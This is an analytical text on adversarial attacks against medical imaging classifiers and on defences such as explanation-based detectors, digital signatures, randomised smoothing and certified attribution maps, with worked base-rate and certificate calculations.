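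A plausible map is evidence for a label only if correct labels have plausible maps more often than wrong ones do. Han and colleagues' ratings do not show whether this is true, because they report average scores without separating the network's correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose the software marks 100 spots as nodules and 80 of them are nodules. If 64 of the 80 correct marks and 16 of the 20 wrong ones have plausible maps, a mark with a plausible map is right 80% of the time, the same as a mark without one. If only 4 of the 20 wrong marks have plausible maps, a mark with a plausible map is right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

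In that better case, implausible maps would be even more informative. Of the 32 marks with implausible maps, only 16 would be correct, so the radiologist would have good reason to doubt any such mark. A hospital could measure these rates with its own scans and follow-up results, without knowing whether the maps are faithful. The rates would hold only for images like those it measured, and an attacker who learned that radiologists check the maps could look for a change that produces both a false mark and a plausible map.

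## Detectors that reject medical inputs by looking at their explanations

A detector can calculate an explanation of the classifier's output for each scan, compare it with the explanations of ordinary scans, and flag the scan if they differ too much. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tried this on small photographs and handwritten digits, using SHAP values from a network's internal layers. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, applied the idea to chest X-rays and patient records. Their detector uses explanations of the classifier's output but doesn't explain its own decisions, so when it rejects a scan, a clinician may learn no more than she would from any other detector.

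### From SHAP values to a flag

Watson and Al Moubayed began with three ordinary classifiers. The first detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (82% accuracy). The second uses the same hospital's intensive care records to predict whether a patient will die (81%). The third predicts high blood pressure (73%) from the Henan-Renmin records, which contain only 62 features per patient. Attacks reduced their accuracy to 0%, 43% and 44%, respectively.

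The anomaly version of the X-ray detector works in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on genuine X-rays and calculate a SHAP value for each pixel.
2. Train an autoencoder on these values. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Because it practises only on genuine X-rays, it becomes good at rebuilding the patterns they usually produce.
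3. For a new X-ray, calculate the SHAP values, pass them through the autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original values and the rebuilt ones.
4. Flag the X-ray if the error is too large. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, decides where "too large" begins.

Suppose, to simplify, that an explanation consists of three numbers measuring the influence of the heart, the lungs and the upper chest, and that the autoencoder always returns the usual pattern of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. An ordinary X-ray with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has a mean squared error of (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007. An attacked X-ray with values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has an error of (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.11. If the threshold is 0.05, the detector accepts the first X-ray and flags the second.

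The real X-rays showed a similar contrast. In Watson and Al Moubayed's example, the influential pixels clustered in the chest before the attack and were scattered across the image afterwards, although the two images looked the same.

They also built supervised detectors, which learn from the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked inputs. The table gives the percentage of inputs each detector classified correctly. The X-ray experiments used two attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack limits the Euclidean size of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel.

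| Detector | Intensive care records | Henan-Renmin records | X-rays, same attack as in training | X-rays, the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, simple network | 77 | 81 | 99–100 | 46–58 |
| Supervised, convolutional network | – | – | 100 | 55–65 |
| Anomaly, plain autoencoder | 65 | 53 | 79 | 77–79 |
| Anomaly, variational autoencoder | 66 | 53 | 85–88 | 86–88 |
| Older method using hidden activations | 67 | 67 | 83–84 | 66–72 |
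| Older method that hides one feature at a time | – | – | 71–78 | 71 |

The test sets contained equal numbers of genuine and attacked inputs, so guessing would score about 50%. The simple supervised detector was almost perfect on the attack it was trained on. When it was trained on projected gradient descent and tested on the other attack, it scored 58%, and with the attacks swapped it scored 46%. The variational autoencoder, which adds some randomness to the code, did equally well on both attacks. But on the Henan-Renmin records it was barely better than guessing, and the older method based on hidden activations beat it. Watson and Al Moubayed claim an improvement of more than 10 percentage points in all settings. This is roughly true if one picks their best detector for each column, but a hospital would have to choose one before knowing which attack it would face.

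It is also unclear how much the anomaly version depends on the attack. In the paper, the support vector machine separates genuine errors from adversarial ones, so it needs some attacked examples. In their conference slides, Watson and Al Moubayed describe a one-class version that would need only genuine examples.

The attack on patient records disturbed the SHAP values less and was harder to detect. Watson and Al Moubayed think this is because the attack uses saliency scores to choose its changes. They left attacks that deliberately keep the SHAP values normal to future work.

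### What the clinician learns

In the three-number example, the detector could flag a genuine X-ray of a patient with a pacemaker, a small device under the skin of the upper chest. The classifier may have learned that people with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, so its explanation might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives an error of about 0.107. This is almost the same as the error for the attacked X-ray, so the clinician cannot tell from the error whether an X-ray is genuine or attacked.

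The software could truthfully report only an unusual pattern. Like an unusual distance in the hidden layers, this is evidence of an anomaly but doesn't establish tampering, since an ordinary mistake by the classifier could also cause it. Watson and Al Moubayed note that their supervised detectors are also meant to flag genuine images that the classifier gets wrong, because one common definition of "adversarial" covers any input that the model misclassifies. Under that definition, a flag might mean only that the label is doubtful.

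The hospital could show her the heatmap next to a typical one. If the bright area lay exactly over the pacemaker, she would have a likely innocent explanation for the rejection and a reason to distrust the classifier on patients with pacemakers. She would learn much less from a scattered heatmap, since she has no way of knowing what besides an attack scatters the pixels. The display would therefore help her more to clear innocent scans than to confirm an attack.

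False alarms may also be more common for patients who are ill. Watson and Al Moubayed report that the anomaly detectors wrongly flagged a higher proportion of X-rays with an enlarged heart than of X-rays without one. X-rays with an enlarged heart made up 29% of the collection but 40% of the detectors' mistakes, so the detectors were about 1.6 times as likely to make a mistake on a patient with the disease as on one without it. If the software abstains when an X-ray is flagged, patients who are ill will go without its help more often.

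### Ninety tampered scans among 5,085 flags

As with the launcher labels over farmland, the value of a flag depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and that someone has tampered with 100 of them. The detector catches 90% of the tampered scans and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- tampered scans flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- genuine scans flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
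- all flags: 90 + 4,995 = 5,085

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct. The hospital gets about 14 flags a day, but a correct one comes only about every four days. Staff who investigate each flag would probably stop taking them seriously within weeks. An unflagged scan has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having been tampered with.

Nobody knows the true rate of tampering. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be too high for a normal year, but it could be far too low during an attack. If criminals altered 10,000 of the 100,000 scans to extort a ransom, the same detector would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. To judge a flag, the clinician therefore needs to know whether other scans in the hospital are being altered, which she can't learn from an explanation of her patient's scan.

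Better detectors only slightly raise the share of flags that are correct. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) adds faint random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes by more than a threshold. The noise hardly affects the output for most genuine images but tends to undo an attack. Across chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 scans were tampered with, it would raise about 3,092 flags, of which 3% would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

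This method offers a more useful reason for rejecting an image than an odd SHAP pattern. The software could report that its answer changed from "normal" to "pneumonia" after a barely visible change to the image. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska treat the new answer as the probable true class, so the radiologist would know what to look for. But the answer could change in the same way for a borderline image that nobody has tampered with.

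A detection rate is close to meaningless here without a false-alarm rate, yet some researchers have published only the detection rate. Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a detector for face recognition, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. AmI strengthens the neurons linked to features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags the image if this changes which person the network identifies. Its original test set contained only attacked images, so it could not reveal any false alarms.

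In Ma and Ye's rerun, the detector caught 19% and 40% of two kinds of patch attack at its default setting, compared with the 97% and 98% originally reported. They could reproduce the published figures only by adjusting one setting, mostly to a different value for each attack. In another test, a more aggressive setting caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the network, but it flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images the network had classified correctly. The results also varied with the operating system. A hospital using such a detector would have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates on its own computers rather than rely on the published accuracy.

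### Attackers who allow for the defence

All these figures are for attackers who ignore the detector. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five published defences against attackers who took the defence into account. These attackers made no larger changes to the images than those in the original studies. The table gives the defended systems' accuracy, in per cent, on images from each kind of attacker.

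| Defence | Images | Original attack | Attack that allows for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads the last hidden layer | Chest X-rays | 90.4 | 4 |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in cleaning step | Chest X-rays | 43.2 | 3 |
| Changed network layers | Chest X-rays | 50 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training with a detector | Chest X-rays | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training with a detector | Retinal scans | 52.1 | 14.1 |

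Levy and colleagues conclude that these defences provide no security. This slightly overstates the results for the last two defences in the table, which kept some accuracy. The conclusion is also less certain because the team had to rebuild the defences, using a different underlying network in two cases. Still, the first three results strongly support it. The team attacked the cleaning step without full knowledge of the network, so keeping the network secret would not have been enough to protect it.

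The detector in the first row wrongly flagged 5% of clean scans, the same rate as in the calculation above. If it caught only 4 of the hospital's 100 tampered scans, it would flag 4,999 scans in total and be right about 0.08% of them. A flagged scan would then be slightly less likely to be tampered with than a scan picked at random. The detector's score on its designers' measure fell from 96.9 to 0. If that score reflects how well the detector ranks scans by suspicion, as it appears to, the detector ranked every attacked scan as less suspicious than every clean one.

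None of the five defences uses SHAP values, so the experiment doesn't directly show that Watson and Al Moubayed's detector would fail. But their detector has not passed such a test, and several of these defences also looked effective before someone tested them this way.

### Signing the scan

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure their networks and use digital signatures. A signature lets a hospital check whether a file has changed since the scanner produced it, whereas a detector can only estimate this from the image.

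The scanner first runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. In practice, changing even one pixel produces a different code. The scanner then encrypts the code with a private key that only it holds, producing a signature that is sent with the file. Before using the image, the classifier or the radiologist's workstation decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, hashes the file again and rejects the file if the two codes differ. According to Levy and colleagues, DICOM, the usual format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

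In the earlier hip patient's case, the radiologist saw only "image not analysed". A failed signature check would have justified the much better message "This file differs from the one the scanner signed." Anyone with the public key could repeat the check and get the same answer. If the scanner or a backup still held the original, the hospital could compare the two files and find the changed pixels. The reason for the rejection also doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the manufacturer could replace the network without changing what a rejection means.

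The check has limits that staff would need to understand:

- It shows that the file changed, but not who changed it or why. Suppose that, besides the 100 tampered scans, the hospital's archive compresses 500 genuine scans without signing them again. Then 600 scans fail the check and 1 in 6 of them is a tampered one. But every one of the 600 rejections is correct about the file, and a technician could trace the 500 to the archive fairly quickly.
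- It doesn't cover anything that happened before the scanner signed the file. Someone could infect the scanner itself, or a patient could hide an object under his gown.
- A thief with the private key could sign altered scans, and they would pass.
- A missing signature proves nothing if some of the hospital's scanners cannot create one.
- A valid signature doesn't make the diagnosis right, since the classifier can misread a genuine scan.

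Levy and colleagues argue that medicine is unusually well suited to signatures because the hospital controls an image from the moment it is created. An army could also sign its drone images, which would stop an enemy from altering them on the way to the captain. But an image of the launcher under patterned netting would still pass the check, because the netting was there when the camera took the picture.

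### Showing where the change is

Some newer detectors give a reason for flagging an input. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) looks for CT scans in which a lung nodule has been inserted or removed with a generative model. Its network divides each slice of the scan into small patches and gives each patch a weight. It then gives each slice a weight and combines the slices. Multiplying the patch weights by the slice weights produces a three-dimensional heatmap that should be brightest where the scan was edited.

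Pontorno and colleagues trained the network on edits from one generative model and tested it on edits from others. Its AUC was 92.0%, meaning a randomly chosen edited scan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one 92% of the time. The network scored 70.6% on the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest spot of the heatmap falls inside the edited region. They say the network learned to locate edits from labels for whole scans, although the first stage of training also used the known positions of the nodules to select the edited slices.

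A radiologist can check this kind of reason by looking at the spot, comparing it with an older scan and asking for the original file. But if the heatmap points to the wrong place, she may find nothing there and dismiss a correct flag.

Pontorno and colleagues also tested a variant that replaced the weighting method with self-attention, in which each patch's description absorbs information from all the others. The AUC rose slightly, to 93.5%, but the pointing score fell to 6.0%. A buyer who compared the two versions by AUC alone would choose the one whose heatmaps are nearly useless. The variant's weights are still part of the calculation that produces the flag, which is the reason Pontorno and colleagues give for calling their preferred heatmap more faithful than an ordinary saliency map. But a weight is informative about a place in the body only if the patch's description still belongs to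 that place.

The method suits edits confined to one area of the image. An adversarial example may contain faint noise across the whole image, which would leave no particular spot to show. Pontorno and colleagues have not yet tested the method on other parts of the body, or on scans from several hospitals with different settings.

### Naming what is unusual

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) explains rejections in terms of concepts instead of locations. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, whatever the cause. The method finds directions in a hidden layer that correspond to recognisable features, which people can name after looking at examples. When a classifier labelled an image "collie", the detector's decision depended mainly on concepts that the researchers named "furry dog skin" and "oval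 dog face". A user can compare a rejected image's concept scores with those of normal collies to see which scores differ.

To check whether the concepts really account for the detector's decisions, Choi and colleagues rebuild the hidden layer from the concept scores alone and run the detector on the rebuilt version. They call the result detection completeness:

detection completeness = (best AUC using only the concepts − 0.5) / (original AUC − 0.5)

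Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the original detector has an AUC of 0.9 and the version limited to concepts reaches 0.8, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, so the concepts miss a quarter of the detector's advantage over guessing. Completeness measures faithfulness across many images, but it cannot guarantee that the explanation of any single rejection is right.

Concepts that explained the classifier well often explained the detector badly. For one simple detector, concepts chosen to explain only the classifier preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy (0.977 on a similar scale) but only 0.774 of the detector's performance. When Choi and colleagues chose concepts to explain both, the detector's figure rose to 0.960. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that an explanation tool built for its nodule classifier will also explain why the detector rejected an X-ray.

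The experiments used photographs of animals, with scenes and textures as the unfamiliar images. In a hospital, an explanation such as "no normal lung texture" might help a radiologist recognise a scan of the wrong body part. It is less clear what the method would show for an adversarial example. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models (2026)* treats out-of-distribution detection and adversarial detection as separate tasks. An attack that makes the network classify a sick lung as healthy may also change the concept scores, since they come from the same hidden layer, and the explanation would then describe a healthy lung.

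Other systems detect attacks with formal explanations, which prove that certain features are enough to determine the label. Some instead classify noisy copies of an image and abstain when the votes on its label are divided.

### Reasons in words

A language model can explain a rejection in ordinary sentences. In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text for suspicious characters, words, structure and meaning. The model then decides whether the text was manipulated, writes a cleaned version and adds a short explanation. The researchers used it to protect an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on film reviews and other non-medical texts. Across three tasks with short texts, the defence reduced the average success rate of one attack from 37.27% to 24.21%.

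Two annotators rated the explanations for 40 attacks that the system had stopped. Clarity averaged 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.99 for a version without step-by-step reasoning. At least one annotator said they would trust the system on similar texts in 72.5% of cases, up from 42.5% without that reasoning. The annotators liked the explanations, but the study did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

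The published examples give some reason to doubt the explanations. In one, the system corrected "gurl" to "girl" and explained that the misspelling was probably meant to get past child-safety filters. In another, it changed "gaol" to "goal", gave a similar motive, and wrongly called the two words homophones ("gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way). The attacks in the experiment were meant to change another model's answer, not to get past a filter. In both cases the system was right about the spelling, which anyone can check, but it seems to have invented the motive.

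Correcting "gurl" by hand and submitting the text again would test part of the explanation. If the system still flagged it, the misspelling could not have been the whole reason. Repeating this for many texts would show how often the stated reason affects whether the system flags a text.

Testing the explanations of false alarms would be just as important, since all 40 rated cases were real attacks. If attacks are rare, most flagged texts will be harmless, such as a doctor's badly typed referral letter. A false explanation that the doctor was trying to evade a filter could sound as convincing as a correct one.

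Cleaning the text could also alter a genuine message. In one film review, the system undid a real attack by replacing "hate" with "love", because "hate" contradicted the rest of the review. Suppose a patient writes that her new tablets have stopped the pain and swelling but that she feels much worse. By the same reasoning, the system might change "worse" to "better" and explain that it had restored the intended meaning. Her doctor would need to see the original message, because the contradiction may be the first sign of a side effect.

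## Randomised smoothing and certified explanations

Levy and colleagues defeated several published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. Randomised smoothing provides a certificate that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the label, however much the attacker knows about the defence. This certificate does not cover a heatmap displayed beside the label, which needs a separate certificate.

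### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. They take any classifier f and build from it a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise hides part of the detail:

g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + η) = c

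Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them by voting:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, classify each with f, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Make a much larger number of fresh copies (100,000 in most of Cohen and colleagues' experiments) and count how many get the candidate class. Reusing the first 100 would flatter the candidate, because it won that vote partly by luck.
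3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of the candidate class. Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1% risk that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, for example, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

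The proof considers the worst case. The vote measures only the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class. Of all the classifiers with that share, the easiest to defeat has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For such a classifier, a share of p puts the image exactly σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that far to bring the vote down to half. The toy mole classifier has a straight boundary, so it can be used to check this formula. Its mole lies 0.3/√5, or about 0.134, from the boundary. Noise of 0.1 gave 91% of the votes to "malignant", and 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.91) is also about 0.134. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote alone.

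Suppose the chest X-ray software smooths a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the classifier labels 90,300 of 100,000 copies "nodule", p is 0.90 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, alters each pixel by 0.32/224 = 0.0014, or about a third of one grey level in 255. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so an attacker who stays inside the radius could change about 6,700 pixels by one level each, or a single pixel by about 80 levels.

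These changes are small compared with the training attack in the Aachen study, which could move every pixel by 0.005. On an image of this size, that change has a length of 1.12, three and a half times the certified radius. Adding copies increases the radius only slightly. With 1,000 copies and the same share of votes, p would be about 0.87 and the radius 0.28. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be about 0.95, because no finite number of votes can prove that p is 1.

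More noise gives larger radii but makes the image harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with f trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that get the correct label and a radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
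|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

Noise that leaves a dog recognisable could easily hide a faint nodule. But larger images tolerate more noise, and hospital X-rays have far more pixels than these photographs.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would need about 127 days to certify them all on one graphics card. Newer methods replace most of the voting with an approximation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the classifier as roughly linear near the image, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. A hospital would have to check that the approximation holds for its own scans, including altered ones.

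### What the certificate covers

The certificate for the X-ray holds with 99.9% confidence, but only for that image and for changes with a Euclidean length below 0.32. Among 100,000 certified scans, one would expect at most about 100 to have a radius that is too large.

Like the mole's margin, it also lets the radiologist rule out any earlier change smaller than 0.32 as the cause of the label, which none of the detectors in the previous section could guarantee.

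The certificate does not show that the label is correct. If f mistakes a rib for a nodule in 90% of the noisy copies, the wrong label gets the same radius of 0.32. The certificate also does not protect against most other kinds of change. Rotating an image by a few degrees alters many pixels by large amounts, so the change has a very large Euclidean length even though the content is the same.

The certificate also does not cover the confidence score. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, point out that a classifier may keep the correct label under attack while becoming badly over- or underconfident. They try to bound the gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right, for changes of length up to 0.1. They group predictions by confidence and, for each group, add the gap on clean images, an allowance for small samples, and an allowance for how far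 an attack could move the confidence.

On eight medical image collections, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups when the classifier was a transformer, a common type of network. But for the two smaller transformers, it differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. A clinician could do little with a score of 0.9 that might be off by 0.4. The third allowance also relies on the gradient at the clean image, which only approximates how far the confidence can move, so this certificate is weaker than Cohen and colleagues'. On three collections whose test images differed from the earlier ones, the bound for an older type of network held for only 23% to 57% of the groups.

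### Abstaining when the vote is close

When no certified radius is needed, the software can take a vote over far fewer noisy copies. It returns the leading class if the lead is too large to put down to chance, and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies, two classes and a 0.1% risk of error, it needs a vote of at least 67 to 33 to return a class.

How often the software abstains therefore depends partly on how much computing the hospital pays for. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Staff can respond to an abstention by running the vote again with more copies, and few of the defences discussed so far give them such an option. If the software still abstains, the image lies very close to a boundary between classes, whether or not an attacker moved it there.

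An attacker can also cause abstentions on purpose, which would serve the launcher's crew as well as a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the right class with just over half of the votes. The label of g has not changed, so the certificate still holds, but the vote is nearly tied and the software usually abstains.

They suggest certifying a margin instead of a bare majority. By their proof, guaranteeing that the right class keeps at least two-thirds of the votes would shrink the radius in the X-ray example from 0.32 to 0.25 × (1.28 − 0.43) = 0.21. With 1,000 copies, a two-thirds majority would almost never lead to an abstention.

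### A trial on COVID-19 X-rays and skin lesions

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) adapts the voting idea for medical classifiers that hospitals already use and cannot easily retrain. It adds "salt-and-pepper" noise to each copy, which turns random pixels black or white, then applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The existing classifier labels the cleaned copies, and MedRDF returns the most common label or abstains if the vote is close. It also gives the doctor a "Robust Metric" based on the votes. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors accept results with a high value and re-examine those with a low one.

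They tested it on chest X-rays with three classes (COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and normal) and on small images of seven kinds of skin lesion. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels in 255. With 1,000 copies per image, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Images | No attack | Repeated fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
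| Skin lesions | 69.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 65.6 |

The method takes about a second per X-ray, which would be fast enough for a clinic. Oddly, it did better on X-rays attacked with projected gradient descent than on clean ones. The test set held only about 390 X-rays, so the difference is roughly seven images and may be chance. Another likely reason is that the attacks targeted the underlying classifier and ignored the noise, filter and vote. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who accounted for all three would do more damage.

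The formula for the radius doesn't apply here, because it requires Gaussian noise. The noise level also has to be chosen carefully. With a different network, accuracy on clean X-rays fell from 93.4% at the lowest noise level to 77.4% at three times that level and 30.0% at six times, which is no better than guessing among three classes. The median filter, like other cleaning steps, could also erase a lesion a few pixels wide.

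The Robust Metric describes how the copies voted. It could guide a doctor only if someone had checked that results with a high value are more often right, as with the plausible maps from Aachen.

Other researchers have used Gaussian noise on medical images, so the formula does apply. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) uses it for networks that outline organs or lesions, and *SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses it for a model that answers questions about medical images. The latter system adds noise to the image, extracts the final answer from each output and takes the most common one. The guarantee therefore covers the answer but not any reasoning the model writes with it.

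### Changing the map without changing the label

Researchers have shown repeatedly that a change to the input too small to see can drastically alter an attribution map while the label stays the same. An attacker might do this to hide that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, or to make a correct result look absurd. Ordinary noise may also change the map.

The mole classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose training has left a tiny ripple in its score:

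2·x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the mole still scores about 0.3 and is classified as "malignant". But a gradient map measures slope, and the slope for evenness of colour is now −1 + 10·cos(1000·x₂), which swings between −11 and 9. A change of 0.003 in x₂ can move the slope from one extreme to the other, so the map can show an even colour as strong evidence for cancer before the change and strong evidence against it afterwards. Both maps give the slope correctly. Certifying the label would not reveal the problem, because the label is stable.

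If the software adds noise of 0.1 to x₂ many times and averages the slopes, the ripple's positive and negative swings cancel and the result is very close to −1. Smoothing can therefore stabilise an explanation map as well as a predicted label.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a guarantee. Earlier certificates for maps gave one number per image, such as a lower bound on the overlap between the original and altered maps. Anani and colleagues wanted to know which pixels a user could rely on.

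They treat the map as a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a class. This let them use a method from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and draw a map for each copy.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as "important" and the rest as "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, test whether it has the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ, usually 0.75.
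4. Certify the pixels that pass as important or unimportant, and abstain on the others.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified pixels keep their marks under any change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.15, this radius is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit would let an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one level each. If the X-ray software certified a label to 0.32 and its map to 0.10, the two guarantees would both hold only for changes up to 0.10.

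Raising τ increases the radius but requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, no pixel passed with any method, because 100 copies were too few. A pixel whose true probability is 0.95 gets the same mark in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, so even full agreement cannot show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is above 0.95.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. When the methods scored the image's pixels directly, RISE and LRP did best, and most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and LRP passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Nearly all the methods did better when they scored the network's final layer and enlarged the result, which gives a coarser map.

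The share of certified pixels includes those certified as unimportant, so it is easy to misread. If K is 10, a map could be 90% certified and still have no pixels certified as important for a doctor to rely on.

RISE is also slow. This study used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the network, which would take about 11 minutes per image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. The study also used photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, whereas a radiologist would most want a reliable map for a doubtful scan.

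### Whether a certified map is faithful

A constant map would get a perfect certificate even if it were useless. In the experiments, two gradient methods produced an almost constant grid pattern at the final layer of the older, convolutional networks, and they had the highest share of certified pixels of any method. Anani and colleagues then arranged four photographs in a square and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell on the correct photograph. The two gradient methods did no better than chance, while RISE, LRP and a related masking method were almost perfect when K was 10.

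Anani and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the certified important pixels, starting with the most important, and recording how far the confidence of the network, ResNet-18, fell. At the image level, LRP and RISE caused the steepest falls, which is good evidence that their certified pixels mattered to the network. At the final layer, however, deleting the useless grid patterns also caused a steep fall. Anani and colleagues think the deletions themselves disrupted the network. A fall in confidence is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the map also passes another test.

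Their conclusion that certified maps are "robust, interpretable, and faithful" seems right for LRP and RISE in these tests but too broad for the other methods.

Averaging over noise also affects which classifier the map describes. In the mole example, the smoothed slope of −1 describes the smoothed classifier well but the original one poorly at that exact point, where the slope might be 9. If a hospital takes its labels from the original network's output on the scan and its maps from noisy copies of the scan, the maps show how the network behaves around the scan, which may differ from what it did with the scan itself. Taking both from the same noisy copies would bring the label and map closer, although a vote on which pixels matter still doesn't explain a vote on the class.

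The certificate also covers only a pixel's rank, so a pixel can be in the top 10% even when the whole map is nearly zero, as it can be after adversarial training. A pixel certified as important may also not be enough to determine the label. Showing that a set of pixels is enough requires the formal proofs in the next section.

### Whether stability belongs to the model

Manufacturers may want to advertise that a network's explanations are stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that this claim is meaningless unless it names the attribution method, just as a claim of statistical significance needs to name the test.

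They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and saved each network after training only its last part, then again after training all of it. They then compared the maps from the two stages on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. Overlap is the area both maps highlight divided by the area either highlights, so 1 means no change.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
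|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability belongs to the pair.

Their data support this less firmly than they suggest. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the network clearly matters. The change in the leading network between methods also depends on how they averaged the results. They weighted the classes to give rare diseases more influence, and as a result tuberculosis, with 141 of 3,354 test images, made up more than half of the result. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which they class as negligible. Pneumonia is the only disease for which the leading network differs between the two methods.

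The experiment compares maps before and after further training, so it also doesn't measure stability in the usual sense. A stability test would keep the network fixed and change the image slightly. A network that has learned to classify on better grounds ought to get a different map.

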